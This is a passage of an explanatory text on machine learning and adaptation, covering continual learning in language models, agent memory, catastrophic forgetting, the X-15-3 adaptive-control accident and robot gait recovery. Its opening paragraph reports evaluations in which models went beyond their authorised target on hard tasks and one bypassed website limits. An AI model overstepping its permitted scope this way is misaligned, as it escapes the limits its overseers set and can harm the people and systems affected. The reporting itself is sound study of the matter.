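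Developers can apparently reduce such behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test in which a model faces a difficult or impossible task and might go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the safeguards it has in normal use, went beyond the target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. That is a large improvement on one kind of obstacle, but it may not transfer to others. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, a precaution that does not depend on such transfer.

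## Do machines go on learning once they are in use?

A language model's internal numbers usually stay as they were when training ended, so a model that works around a restriction on a website may do the same again tomorrow. An office worker who gets into trouble for forcing a locked filing cabinet, by contrast, will probably ask first next time. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, regard this lack of learning as a basic difference between present AI and children, and write that AI models "learn essentially nothing" once deployed.

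A toddler with a new toy may bang it about to see what happens, copy another child, do what her father tells her, or stop and imagine what else it could do. She moves between these ways of learning without anyone arranging it. Teams of engineers in effect do an AI model's learning for it. They collect and clean the data, decide the order of the training stages, choose what to reward and measure the results. If the model then fails in use, they build a new one.

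Dupoux and colleagues think this helps explain why AI systems do poorly under distribution shift. A bigger training set can't solve this, because there are always more rare cases and the world keeps changing. They say that animals have three abilities that AI lacks: selecting what to learn from, switching between ways of learning, and sensing how well they are doing. Together these are close to what we have called self-direction, but they don't include revising one's aims.

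### Observation, action and control

They divide learning into two kinds. *System A* learns by observation. At six months, babies can tell monkey faces apart as well as human ones. By nine months they have specialised in human faces, though nobody has rewarded them for it. For a machine, the training objective is

θ* = arg min over θ of E[ L( f_θ(x_in), x_tar ) ]

- x is a piece of raw data, such as a sentence. A task generator turns it into an input, x_in, and a target, x_tar. "The cat sat on the mat" might become "The cat sat on the" and "mat".
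- θ stands for the system's internal numbers, and f_θ(x_in) is what the system produces from the input with those numbers.
- L, the loss, measures how far this is from the target, and E averages the loss over all the data.
- "arg min" means the value of θ that makes the average smallest. That value is θ*.

*System B* learns by acting. Watching adults doesn't help a baby much with walking, so babies roll, crawl, stand up and fall over until they manage it. Here the objective is to find the policy π that maximises

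J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ × r(sₜ, aₜ) ], summed over the steps t = 0, 1, 2, … T

- π, the policy, is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and J(π) is the policy's score.
- sₜ is the situation at step t, aₜ is the action the agent takes in it, and r is the reward for taking that action there.
- γ is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.81 after two steps and about 0.35 after ten. Samuel reduced the scores of distant wins for the same reason.
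- E averages over chance, since the same action does not always have the same result.

Engineers have to supply the data, the task generator and the loss for the first formula, and usually the reward for the second.

Each system could make up for weaknesses in the other. Observation alone has trouble distinguishing causes from coincidences and cannot collect missing data. Trial and error needs an enormous number of attempts. If the agent explores where System A's predictions fail, it wastes fewer attempts and produces better data for System A.

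*System M* would control all this without handling images or movements itself. It would monitor a few summary signals, such as prediction error and uncertainty, and connect or disconnect the other parts in response. Suppose a household robot lifts the lever on an unfamiliar tap and no water comes. System M could first let it try other movements. If the errors stayed high, System M could point the cameras at a person using the tap, and at night it could replay the day's recordings for further training. Children seem to have something similar. Infants pay most attention to sequences that are neither too simple nor too complicated, and older children sometimes ask for help when they realise they don't know something.

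### Breeding a learner

The three systems are hard to build separately, because each needs the others to be working already. Evolution solved this problem for animals, which are born with a nervous system that is already highly organised. Dupoux and colleagues therefore propose two loops, one inside the other:

1. A set of numbers φ, which plays the part of a genome, specifies the starting state of Systems A and B and the whole of System M.
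2. The agent lives in a simulated world. Systems A and B learn, while System M keeps the same rules throughout.
3. When the agent's life ends, a fitness function scores it.
4. An optimisation program adjusts φ to improve the score, and new agents start from the new φ.

People would write only the fitness function and the simulated worlds. Turing's proposal for a child machine also combined education with a separate selection process, but he expected the experimenter to do the selecting by hand.

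The main difficulty is the amount of data the design needs. The outer loop gets only one data point from each complete life, so it needs millions of lives, each with millions of observations, or at least a trillion observations in total. The three researchers call their design a blueprint and think fully autonomous learners with a broad scope are probably decades away.

Even if the plan worked, the learner would only partly direct itself. It would select what to learn from and respond to its own uncertainty, but it could not change System M's rules or the standard the outer loop had used to judge its ancestors. This is not a decisive objection, since children did not choose to find faces interesting or burns painful either. But it does mean that the blueprint does not by itself provide for double-loop learning, in which the learner questions the goal.

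A system described as autonomous can also do less on its own than the word suggests. *The Path to Autonomous Learners* (Abi Akl, 2022) describes a program that starts with a small network of general concepts and four logical rules. When the researcher enters Paris as a location, the program adds that Paris is also an object and has a latitude. The program extends its own knowledge, but a person wrote the rules and chose every new item.

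### Learning within a conversation

The internal numbers of most deployed models essentially do not change during use, but the systems that people build around them can change more. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) survey the ways such systems can change after training in *Continual Learning in Transition*. They count only changes that affect what the system does later, so they exclude extra computing time spent on a single answer, which usually has no lasting effect.

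| Route | What changes | How long it lasts | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current conversation | The text in front of the model | Until the conversation ends or outgrows the available space | The user, and the model through what it looks up or tries |
| Notes and memory | Files or a database outside the model | Until somebody or something edits them | The model, the developer or both |
| Training during use | Some of the internal numbers | From a single text to indefinitely, depending on the design | The developer chooses the method, and whatever the system meets supplies the data |
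| Retraining | Many or all of the internal numbers | Until the next version | The maker |

Changes near the top of the table take fewer resources and are easier for people to inspect than changes to the internal numbers, but they are less stable.

A good model can play an invented card game as soon as a user pastes in the rules. Epoch AI's *CL-bench* describes a test of this ability by researchers at Tencent and Fudan University. The test has 1,899 tasks about such things as fictional legal systems, so that a model cannot rely on what it learned in training. GPT-6 Astra's results on games without instructions show that a model can also work out the rules.

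The available space, called the context window, now holds a million or more word fragments in some models, but models use some parts of a long text less well than others. When the window fills up, software often replaces the history with a summary. This works badly if the summary leaves out the reason for a decision. For example, a programming agent may have found after many attempts that an odd-looking setting makes its program faster. If the summary omits this reason, the agent may later remove the setting while tidying the code.

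*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures how much agents benefit from experience. In one of its six tasks, an agent answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews with obscure labels. Prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. The agent can run up to 15 exploratory queries for each question and scores higher the fewer it uses, so remembering how the database works helps. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and reformat columns, which makes some of this knowledge wrong.

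They ran each system twice, with and without access to its earlier experience, and calculated

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 0.2 without experience and 0.4 with it, out of a maximum of 1, has a gain of 0.2/0.8, or 25%. The best gain was 25.4%, for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in the context window. The results for GPT-5.4 show how the same model did with different kinds of memory.

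| How GPT-5.4 kept its experience | Gain | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the context window | 20.1% | $18 |
| Mem0, which extracts memories and retrieves relevant ones | 20.2% | $18 |
| ACE, which maintains a "playbook" | 8.6% | $63 |
| A notepad that the model edits | 7.8% | $14 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that simply keeping the history works better than dedicated memory systems. That holds for the playbook and the notepad, but Mem0 did as well as the history on gain, and the margins of error for the first two rows are 6 to 9 percentage points.

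The agents often stuck to a mistaken early belief about the database even when feedback showed their answers were wrong. In Piaget's terms, they failed to accommodate. An agent that doesn't notice its beliefs are failing has little reason to look for better ones, even if it can run any query.

### Notes and "dreaming"

Those models date from the first half of 2026, and newer ones make better use of notes. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* tests them on an obscure board game about exploring a wilderness. An agent plays ten times and may keep notes. It is told that only the last two games count and that it has to find out for itself which 21 objectives earn points. To see whether practice helps, the researchers compare its better score from those two games with its better score from two games played without practice.

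In July 2026, practice had little or no effect on the agents' performance or made it worse. An outside audit found that the agents left contradictions in their notes and filled the notes with irrelevant anecdotes. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 reached five more objectives with practice than without it in one version of the experiment, and other leading models gained two or three. This is good evidence that deployed systems can learn in the broad sense while their internal numbers stay the same.

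A high score on the game is weaker evidence of learning, because a strong model may play well from the start. GPT-6 Astra's score rose sharply after it exploited a card that let it avoid most of the problems of tiredness and travel. The best human player had found the same trick. Epoch AI banned the card because it wanted to measure learning of the whole game. It rejected the auditors' suggestion to make agents reorganise their notes at regular intervals, because it regards keeping good notes as one of the skills an agent needs.

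Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) explains that an agent taking notes has to decide what is worth remembering before it knows what comes next. In May 2026 the company launched a partial solution called "dreaming", which goes over the notes again later. According to The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn*, the process reads the existing memory and up to 100 past sessions, removes duplicates and outdated entries, and builds a new memory without altering the old one. It can find mistakes that recur across sessions, which an agent working on one session would miss. The name is partly apt, because animals' brains replay recent experience during sleep, which seems to help them form lasting memories.

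Hou and colleagues draw a useful distinction between systems that direct their own learning and systems that rely on their developers to do it. Many programming assistants read a file of rules that the developers revise whenever the assistant does something silly. The assistant's behaviour improves, but the developers do the learning. An agent that writes and corrects its own notes directs its own learning, as does Voyager, which Guanzhi Wang and colleagues built in 2023 to play the video game Minecraft. Voyager proposes its own next task, writes a small program to carry it out, and saves the programs that work in a library. It therefore chooses what to learn next, although the researchers gave it the overall aim of discovering as much as possible.

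Memory can also preserve mistakes. If an agent wrongly records that a supplier closes on Fridays, it may never call the supplier on a Friday again, and so never discover the error. An agent with no memory would make a fresh guess each time.

### Training during use

Some researchers have models adjust their internal numbers during use. In one method, *test-time training*, a model keeps training to predict the next fragment, using the text it is reading. After reading 300 pages of a legal file this way, the model has stored some of the content in its numbers and does not have to keep every page in its input.

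Another method lets a model practise on questions without being given the answers. The model answers the same question many times, treats its most common answer as correct, and is rewarded for each attempt that gives that answer. If six attempts out of ten give 42, those six earn the reward. This can improve performance when the model is right more often than it makes any particular mistake. When its most common answer is wrong, the training makes the model more likely to repeat it.

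The split vote gives some indication of the model's uncertainty, since six out of ten is less convincing than ten out of ten. A student who was that unsure might look the answer up, but this method just pushes the model towards the majority answer. A system can therefore learn without supervision and still have very little self-direction, because the developer has decided in advance how it will respond to uncertainty.

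We know less about systems that learn by changing their internal numbers than about systems that learn by keeping notes. Asawa and colleagues did not test any of the first kind, and most people use models whose numbers stay fixed during use. A smart watch that adapts to its owner's voice is a more familiar example, but its task is narrow and its maker decided exactly what it could adjust.

### Retraining and catastrophic forgetting

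Retraining changes a model most thoroughly. It can also destroy what the model learned before, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. The program that predicted house prices from floor area can illustrate this if we give it a second internal number, v, for the distance from the town centre:

price = w × area + v × distance

Suppose every house has an area of 1. Houses in town are at distance 0 and sell for 3. Houses in a village are at distance 1 and sell for 1. The program first trains on town houses until w is 3. v stays at 0 because it always multiplies a distance of 0. The program then trains only on village houses. Its first prediction is 3, which is 2 too high. The training rule lowers w and v by the same amount at each step and stops when w is 2 and v is −1.

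| Training so far | w | v | Predicted price in town (correct: 3) | Predicted price in the village (correct: 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town houses | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Then village houses only | 2 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Then a mixture of both | 3 | −2 | 3 | 1 |

The program now estimates village prices correctly, but its estimates for town are a third too low, although nothing in town has changed. A human estate agent would be unlikely to make that mistake after a month in the village. The numbers 3 and −2 would have fitted both places, but training on village houses alone did nothing to favour them.

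The last row shows one remedy, *replay*, which mixes old examples with the new. A second remedy protects the numbers that mattered for the earlier task. Here, if the engineer holds w at 3, training can only change v, which goes to −2. In a large network, engineers estimate how important each number was and penalise changes to the more important ones more heavily.

Language models also forget. Hou and colleagues cite experiments in which models lost some of their knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension as developers trained them further to follow new instructions. Some of the knowledge that seemed lost was still there, but the models had stopped applying it properly. In other experiments, adding a small share of the old data kept the losses close to zero in models with up to 10 billion parameters.

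Idan Shenfeld and colleagues found in 2025 that how much a model forgets also depends on the type of training. Reinforcement learning uses the model's own attempts, so it tends to settle on the solution closest to what the model already does. Training a model to imitate answers from elsewhere can change its behavior much more, and it then forgets more.

One of the more practical results comes from *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026), which used data from the engineering company Bosch, where a program predicts when machines need maintenance. Over five years, Bosch began making 25 product configurations while continuing many of the older ones, and the machines generated more data than could be kept. In these experiments, methods designed to prevent forgetting reduced cost-related indicators by more than 40% compared with the alternatives, which included training a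 separate model for each configuration.

This solves a real problem, but it does not make the program more self-directed, because Bosch introduces the new products and engineers decide when and how the program learns about them. The same is true when an AI company trains its next chatbot or a taxi operator sends new software to its whole fleet. However often a user corrects a chatbot, only its maker can decide whether those corrections will affect the next version. Retraining does have one advantage over schooling, since every copy receives the lesson at once.

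### Engineers as teachers

Del Fabbro (2021), in *How to Teach Machines in Artificial Intelligence?*, draws on John Dewey and Gilbert Simondon, a French philosopher of technology, to examine this dependence. Dewey objected to teaching by mere drill. Simondon thought people become alienated from machines when they treat them as finished tools and take no part in how they work. Del Fabbro concludes from case studies that machine-learning models need constant care from engineers and programmers. He warns that if a society trains its models only by drill and conditioning, nobody may take responsibility for what the models do. He proposes instead the kind of work Dewey and Simondon both valued, which unites thinking and practical activity.

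Pupils also need constant care. They don't write their own syllabus, and most would learn little mathematics if left alone with books. If depending on teachers ruled out learning, no schoolchild could be said to learn in the educational sense.

But teachers aim to become unnecessary, with the pupil gradually taking over their jobs. She first checks her own sums, then asks about what she has not understood, and eventually decides what to study. With most retraining, the machine takes over none of this work, and the engineers have to do it again for the next version. Agents with memory do take over some of it, such as when an agent finds a contradiction in its own notes and runs a test to settle it. The engineer who reads the notes afterwards is acting more like a teacher marking homework than a mechanic. The improvement between July and October 2026 suggests that maintaining a machine and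 teaching it will become harder to tell apart.

Researchers disagree about how far this can go. Some think the lack of continual learning is the main obstacle to human-level AI, because notes and long contexts are brittle substitutes for it. Others expect that a system with enough context, memory and computing power will behave just like one that learns continually. Hou and colleagues think memory and notes already do part of what continual learning would do, but that people still have to do too much of the work. We think the board-game results slightly favour the optimists. Five more objectives out of 21 is real progress, but the game had fixed rules and an agent could practise eight times before the attempt that counted.

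None of these routes normally lets a system revise its basic aims, and developers have good reasons to be careful about allowing that. Dupoux and colleagues warn that the more freely a system explores and learns, the harder it is to guarantee that it keeps to its intended objectives. An agent that learns from internal signals such as curiosity could also start to pursue the signal for its own sake, as animals do in addiction. The researchers therefore want people to be able to audit System M and intervene in it. Developers already face a small version of this choice between free learning and human control. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) explains that "dreaming" can update an agent's memory automatically or wait for the developer to review the changes.

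## How do controllers and robots adapt to disturbance and damage, and when does that fail?

Autopilots that adjust themselves in flight have existed since the late 1950s. They change far less than an agent that rewrites its own notes. Often they adjust only one parameter, which engineers chose in advance, so we can follow exactly how the adaptation works and what goes wrong when it fails.

### How a controller adjusts itself

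An aircraft's controller measures how fast the nose is rising or falling, compares this with the rate the pilot wants, and turns the tail surfaces to reduce the difference:

tail angle = gain × error

The best gain depends on the air. Suppose the controller measures the error ten times a second, in degrees per second, and each degree of tail angle removes b degrees per second of error before the next measurement. Then

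next error = error × (1 − b × gain)

In thick air b might be 1, and a gain of 0.5 halves the error at every step. In thin air, where the tail has less to push against, b might be 0.1. The same gain then removes only 5% of the error per step, and the controller needs a gain of 5 to halve it. If the aircraft dives back into thick air with the gain still at 5, each correction is five times the size of the error, so the error changes sign and quadruples at every step.

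An engineer who knows the aircraft well can prepare a schedule of gains for different speeds and altitudes. *Adaptive control* instead works out the gain from the aircraft's response. One simple rule halves the gain whenever the error changes sign, since the last correction must have overshot, and otherwise raises it by a tenth.

| Measurement | Error with the gain fixed at 5 | Error with adaptation | Gain after adaptation |
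|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | −40 | −40 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 160 | 60 | 1.25 |
| 4 | −640 | −15 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 2,560 | −5.6 | 0.69 |
| 6 | −10,240 | −1.8 | 0.76 |

The rule brings the error under control, but only after the error has grown to six times its original size. In Argyris and Schön's terms, this is single-loop learning, because the rule cannot change the controller's target rate.

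The calculation assumes that the tail moves instantly to any angle. With b at 1 and a gain of 1, the controller should then remove any error in one step. If the tail can turn by at most 2 degrees between measurements, the controller still removes an error of 2 in one step. An error of 20 takes four steps to reach zero, but by then the tail is at 8 degrees and cannot return to neutral at once. The error swings to −12, then to 6, then to −2, and settles at zero after 19 steps in all.

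With a gain of 3, even an error of 1 never settles. The tail moves to 2 degrees, back to 0, to −2, back to 0 and so on, always at its maximum speed. Engineers call a self-sustaining oscillation like this a *limit cycle*.

### The X-15-3 and its controller

The X-15 was an American rocket plane that flew 199 times between 1959 and 1968 and reached 6.7 times the speed of sound. A bomber released it at about 45,000 feet (14 km), and it could climb above 350,000 feet (107 km). The air there is too thin for tail surfaces to work, so small rockets called reaction controls turned the plane instead.

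NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains that the US Air Force wanted to test adaptive control on the X-15 because the plane's flying characteristics changed so much and so fast. Honeywell built the controller, the MH-96, and engineers installed it in the X-15-3, the third of three planes.

The MH-96 turned the pilot's stick movement into a desired rate of rotation, subtracted the measured rate and multiplied the difference by the gain. To set the gain, it isolated signals near the frequency at which the control loop would start to oscillate if the gain was too high. It raised the gain when these signals were weaker than a preset level and lowered it when they were stronger. The aim was to always keep the gain as high as possible without letting the plane shake.

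It did well in most respects. In a simulator, it kept the plane flyable even when engineers changed the aerodynamics so much that nobody could have flown it unaided. It also worked when they coated one side of the real plane's tail with half an inch of experimental heat shielding. There were ten electronic failures over the whole programme, and pilots noticed only one. They rated the plane about as highly as the other two X-15s in most phases of flight, and clearly higher during re-entry.

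Not all of the pilots trusted the adaptive control system. Thompson and Welsh report in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems* (1970) that the plane felt perfectly solid until it went out of control, because the system cancelled the changes in stick force that normally warn a pilot of falling speed. The way the system took commands caused this, not the adaptation itself, but a machine that compensates well for a problem can also hide it.

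The gain was often wrong. Turbulence, sharp stick movements and electrical noise all contain some of the frequency that the filter let through, so they lowered the gain when it was already correct. Large, slow commands could overload the electronics and mask the oscillations, which made the gain rise too far. On two flights the tail reached its speed limit of 26 degrees per second while correcting pitch. The same surfaces also controlled roll, so the plane briefly became uncontrollable in roll.

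### The flight of 15 November 1967

The pilot, Major Michael Adams, died on the controller's 65th flight. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, gives a timeline of the accident to the second.

| Time after release | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 min 0 s | An experiment's motor starts arcing and sends electrical noise through the plane |
| 1 min 21 s | Adams reports two malfunction lights |
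| 1 min 33 s | He begins a planned rocking of the wings, banks too far and starts to drift to the right |
| 2 min 58 s | He switches to manual control of the reaction rockets |
| 3 min 54 s | He reports a spin |
| 4 min 23 s | The plane leaves the spin and enters an upside-down dive |
| 4 min 30 s | The tail goes into a limit cycle |
| 4 min 47 s | The plane begins to break up |

The noise kept pushing the gain down. In the lower atmosphere this would hardly have mattered, because the plane handled acceptably even at minimum gain. But the MH-96 also used the gain to control the reaction rockets. To save fuel, it armed them when the average gain rose above 90% and disarmed them when it fell below 60%. The rockets were therefore off most of the time the plane was above the useful atmosphere, and Adams had no light to show this. By bad luck, they had just come back on each time he was due to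 manoeuvre, so the plane responded as he expected.

After he took manual control, he seems to have misread his attitude indicator, which was in a mode that pilots seldom used. He turned the plane further off course until it was flying sideways, and it began to spin.

When the plane came out of the spin, the gain was too high instead of too low. Rapid rotation and large stick movements had masked the signals that normally reduced the gain, so the gain stayed at its maximum while the plane fell into denser air. The tail swept back and forth through 20 degrees at its top speed, taking about three quarters of a second each way. Adams could no longer effectively control pitch or roll.

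### Was the adaptive part to blame?

Thompson and Welsh thought adaptation was only partly to blame for the accident. They listed several changes to the rest of the plane that would have prevented the final oscillation, such as a faster-moving tail or separate surfaces for pitch and roll. But they concluded that the adaptive feature "cannot be absolved", because it was supposed to work despite such practical shortcomings. They also questioned whether most aircraft needed it, since the other X-15s had flown satisfactorily beyond Mach 6 with fixed gains.

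Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (2008), asked what would have happened with a modern adaptive controller. They built a computer model of the plane and the MH-96, and represented the electrical fault as a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface. The simulated plane drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path near the top of the climb, and spun into a dive. The limit cycle also appeared in the simulation.

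They then replaced the MH-96 with their own controller, which has fixed gains for ten points along the planned flight and an adaptive part that corrects them. If the tail can turn only 6 degrees when the controller asks for 20, the missing 14 degrees cause some of the resulting error, and that part of the error isn't evidence that the gains are wrong. The new controller calculates that part and adapts only to the rest. It also keeps its adjustable numbers within a fixed bound, and the design has a mathematical proof of stability. With the same simulated fault, the new controller completed the flight, and the researchers concluded that it would have flown all of the X-15's missions safely.

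That conclusion goes too far. Their description of the plane includes the engine, the two tail surfaces and the rudder, but not the reaction rockets that the noise switched off. It gives a limit on how far the tail can turn but none on how fast, although the real tail was moving at its maximum speed when the plane broke up. The title of their later article, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), suggests a return to the same flight, and its redesigned controller again allows for limits on how far the actuators can move. The simulation usefully shows that a better adaptive controller can cope with the sudden loss of most of one tail surface, but it is not clear that Adams's plane suffered such a loss.

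They reconstructed the flight from radio transcripts because they believed no recorded flight data were available, but Thompson and Welsh had published recordings of the gain in 1970. NASA's engineers used flight data when they reviewed the accident again. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the only accident to kill crew aboard an aerospace vehicle with adaptive flight control. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) examines how the electrical, control and instrument failures together affected Adams's decisions.

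According to a NASA article (2015), an experiment had flown at lower altitudes without trouble, and everyone assumed it would be safe higher up. Nobody had tested it there or knew that its motor contained a high-voltage part, which arced in the thin air. This was a clear case of distribution shift, even though the equipment did not learn.

Barshi and colleagues blame management for not requiring such a test. They also blame the plane's design and the ground controllers for failing to warn Adams. The ground team saw its data become erratic a minute after release but continued to tell him he was "looking real good". The reviewers think he would very likely have survived if the team had aborted the mission.

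So the accounts differ on what the controller did wrong. Dydek and colleagues mainly blame an adaptive method that had no proof of stability, and their remedy is a better adaptive method. The NASA reviewers count the MH-96 among several contributing factors, and think Adams could probably have prevented the final oscillation by switching the controller off. Both groups agree that the oscillation prevented recovery, and the NASA reviewers conclude that it tore the plane apart.

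We find NASA's account of how the flight got into trouble much better supported. But the adaptive part did more harm than listing it as a contributing factor suggests, because it allowed electrical noise to cause the loss of the reaction rockets and later drove the tail into a limit cycle. Fixed gains can also produce limit cycles. *Operational Experiences and Characteristics of the X-15 Flight Control System* (Tremant, 1962) reported them in the X-15's earlier, non-adaptive system when its gain was high. The MH-96 was riskier because it was designed to seek the highest possible gain.

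NASA later returned to adaptive control for its Space Launch System rocket, but gave it a smaller role. A fixed-gain controller does most of the steering. The adaptive part makes that controller more responsive when the rocket strays too far from its intended attitude, and less responsive when unwanted frequencies appear. In 2013 an F/A-18 jet carrying this software flew more than 100 simulated launches, some with extreme faults.

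### Robots that find a new way to walk

Adapting is harder for a walking robot with a broken leg than for an autopilot, because changing one number will rarely make the robot walk again. Engineers used to program such robots to diagnose the fault and then choose a prepared response. This failed if the diagnosis was wrong or nobody had prepared a response to that fault.

Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, did without a diagnosis. They worked with a six-legged robot whose gait depends on 36 numbers, far too many to search by trial and error on the spot. They therefore did most of the searching in advance:

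1. They described each gait by the share of time that each leg spends on the ground, rounded to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. With six legs this gives 5⁶ = 15,625 types of gait.
2. A program simulated millions of gaits on the intact robot and kept the fastest it found of each type. The finished map contained about 13,000 gaits with their predicted speeds.
3. When the real robot slows down, it tries the gait with the best combination of high predicted speed and high uncertainty, and measures the result.
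4. It corrects its prediction for that gait and, to a lesser extent, for similar ones. It stops when it has measured a speed above 90% of the best prediction left in the map.

Suppose the map predicts 0.30 metres per second for gait A, 0.28 for the similar gait B and 0.25 for the very different gait C. The robot tries A and manages only 0.05, because A relies on the broken leg. If B counts as 80% similar to A, the robot lowers its prediction for B by 80% of the 0.25 shortfall, to 0.08. If C counts as 10% similar, its prediction falls only to about 0.23, so the robot tries C next. If C reaches 0.21 and no prediction in the map is now above 0.22, the robot stops searching, because 0.21 is more than 90% of 0.22 (0.198). Because one failed test also changes the predictions for similar gaits, the robot narrows its search far more efficiently than Thorndike's cats did.

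The researchers compared the result with a standard hand-designed gait.

| Condition of the robot | Standard gait (m/s) | After adaptation (m/s, median) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |

After these kinds of damage, the robot typically needed 66 seconds and eight trials to find a good gait. A robotic arm with stuck or misaligned joints adapted in less than two minutes. When the researchers removed the map and searched the 36 numbers directly, they found no gait that worked. The robot's quick learning therefore depended on a great deal of earlier simulation, which Chollet would count in the denominator of his formula.

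A robot at work cannot return to its starting position after every trial. In *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery*, Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and Mouret (2016) therefore had damaged robots continue with their task while learning. The robots recovered, without human help, most of their ability to move among obstacles.

*Evolutionary Gait Reconfiguration in Damaged Legged Robots* (2025) reports high success rates across several kinds of damage and includes tests on a real six-legged robot. Its method first finds a way for the robot to stay stable without one or two legs, then improves the gait. The paper leaves partly damaged legs and real-time feedback to future work.

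*Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage* (Kim, 2026) addresses the problem that a gait may work for a second and then fail. Before deployment, a simulated robot ran each candidate gait for twelve short segments and a final three seconds so that it could predict which gaits would last. After damage, it chose cautiously by subtracting part of the uncertainty from each prediction. If it subtracts half, a gait with a predicted quality of 0.6 and an uncertainty of 0.4 scores 0.4, and one with 0.5 and 0.1 scores 0.45, so the robot chooses the second.

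Kim tested this on 108 simulated cases with a leg torn off, broken or locked. He scored each gait from 0 to 1 on a combination of speed, straightness, energy use and stability. The new method's final gaits scored 0.106 higher on average than those of a comparison method modelled on Cully's, and 0.086 higher than those of a robot that did not adapt. Very poor final gaits were 27.8 percentage points rarer than with the comparison method and 17.6 points rarer than without adaptation. The comparison method therefore did slightly worse than no adaptation.

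This result shows that trial and error can leave a robot worse off when each failed attempt affects the next one. It does not refute Cully and colleagues, since Kim did not reproduce their method and gave all his robots only 24 gaits to choose from. Even with Kim's method, scores remained low after a leg came off or broke.

Kim's robot had also trained with the same three kinds of damage, though on the other legs. Cully's robot had not encountered any of its damage before the test, because its map came from an intact robot. On our definition of an unexpected event, Cully's test was therefore more demanding.

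### What these systems cannot change

Dusparic and Cardozo (2021), in *Adaptation to Unknown Situations as the Holy Grail of Learning-Based Self-Adaptive Systems*, distinguish two kinds of surprise. A system has not experienced a "known unknown" but has some means of dealing with it. Neither the system nor its designers have foreseen an "unknown unknown". To deal with the latter, Dusparic and Cardozo argue, a system needs at least three abilities:

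- *Representation.* It must work out which features of the new situation matter, including ones that it has never recorded before.
- *Lifelong learning.* It must build new behaviour out of old and keep what it learns as further new situations arise.
- *Goal adaptation.* It must recognise when it cannot reach its goal and decide whether reaching part of it is better than failing. It must then find a substitute or propose one to a person.

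The MH-96 could not represent the difference between electrical noise and a gain that was too high, because its gain changer received a single signal in which the two looked the same. Cully's robot has a similar limit. If it measures only the speed of a gait, it cannot distinguish a broken leg from a slippery floor. It can find a faster gait without making that distinction, but it would need to make it if the right response to ice was to turn back.

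The robot also does not create new gaits when it adapts. Its trials change the predicted speeds in the map, but not the gaits, which came from simulation. It still tries to walk as fast as possible, even with two legs missing, when it would do better to stay put and call for help.

Being able to change goals doesn't guarantee doing so in time. During Adams's flight, the people on the ground could have given up the experiments and concentrated on getting him home, but two seconds after he reported a spin, they told him to bring in his experiment and switch on the camera.

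One reply to Dusparic and Cardozo is that a well-chosen space may already contain everything a task needs. Cully's map contained workable gaits for a robot with two missing legs, although nobody had put them there for that purpose. The designers did not have to choose the map's dimensions very carefully either, since picking six at random from a list of 63 ways of describing a gait gave much the same results.

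Melkikh takes the reply much further in *Can an Organism Adapt Itself to Unforeseen Circumstances?*, arguing that no organism, including a human, can learn anything about an object without prior information about it, and that all learning consists of choosing among inborn programs. If he were right, it would be unfair to criticise a robot for doing the same.

But he assumes what he sets out to prove. He defines an intelligent system as one that cannot gain any new independent concepts, even by combining those it has, and then deduces that it cannot extend its knowledge. Yet a child who knows only ten digits can write down a number that nobody has written before. A more modest version of his point is still sound. A fixed set of parts can produce a very large range of behaviour, which helps explain why a fixed space worked so well for Cully's robot.

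We think the reply succeeds for tasks like walking, where designers can measure success directly and include thousands of varied options. It fails if none of these options works, as when a robot has lost all the legs on one side and the map contains only ways of walking. It also fails if the measure of success leaves out something that has started to matter. For example, a robot that selects gaits only for speed may choose one that overheats its remaining motors.

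Designers can enlarge the space and add heat to the measure once they have thought of these cases. Letting the system revise its own goals would cover more of the cases nobody has thought of, but it would also give up some control over what those goals are. Dusparic and Cardozo want research on ethical principles to come first. They also suggest a more limited step, in which the system tells a person that it cannot reach its goal and lists the states it can reach. The X-15-3 did not give the first of these warnings. A warning light for disarmed rockets would have partly provided it.

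## What have driverless taxis done when the road surprised them?

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut off power to about a third of San Francisco, and many of the city's traffic lights went dark. This put a whole fleet of driverless taxis in a situation similar to the one Turing had imagined, of a driver at a faulty traffic light, and many of the taxis stopped in the road and stayed there.

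The taxis belonged to Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. By late 2026 its driverless cars were carrying passengers in 15 American cities. US law requires Waymo to file public reports on safety defects, so outsiders can follow much of what went wrong and how the company responded.

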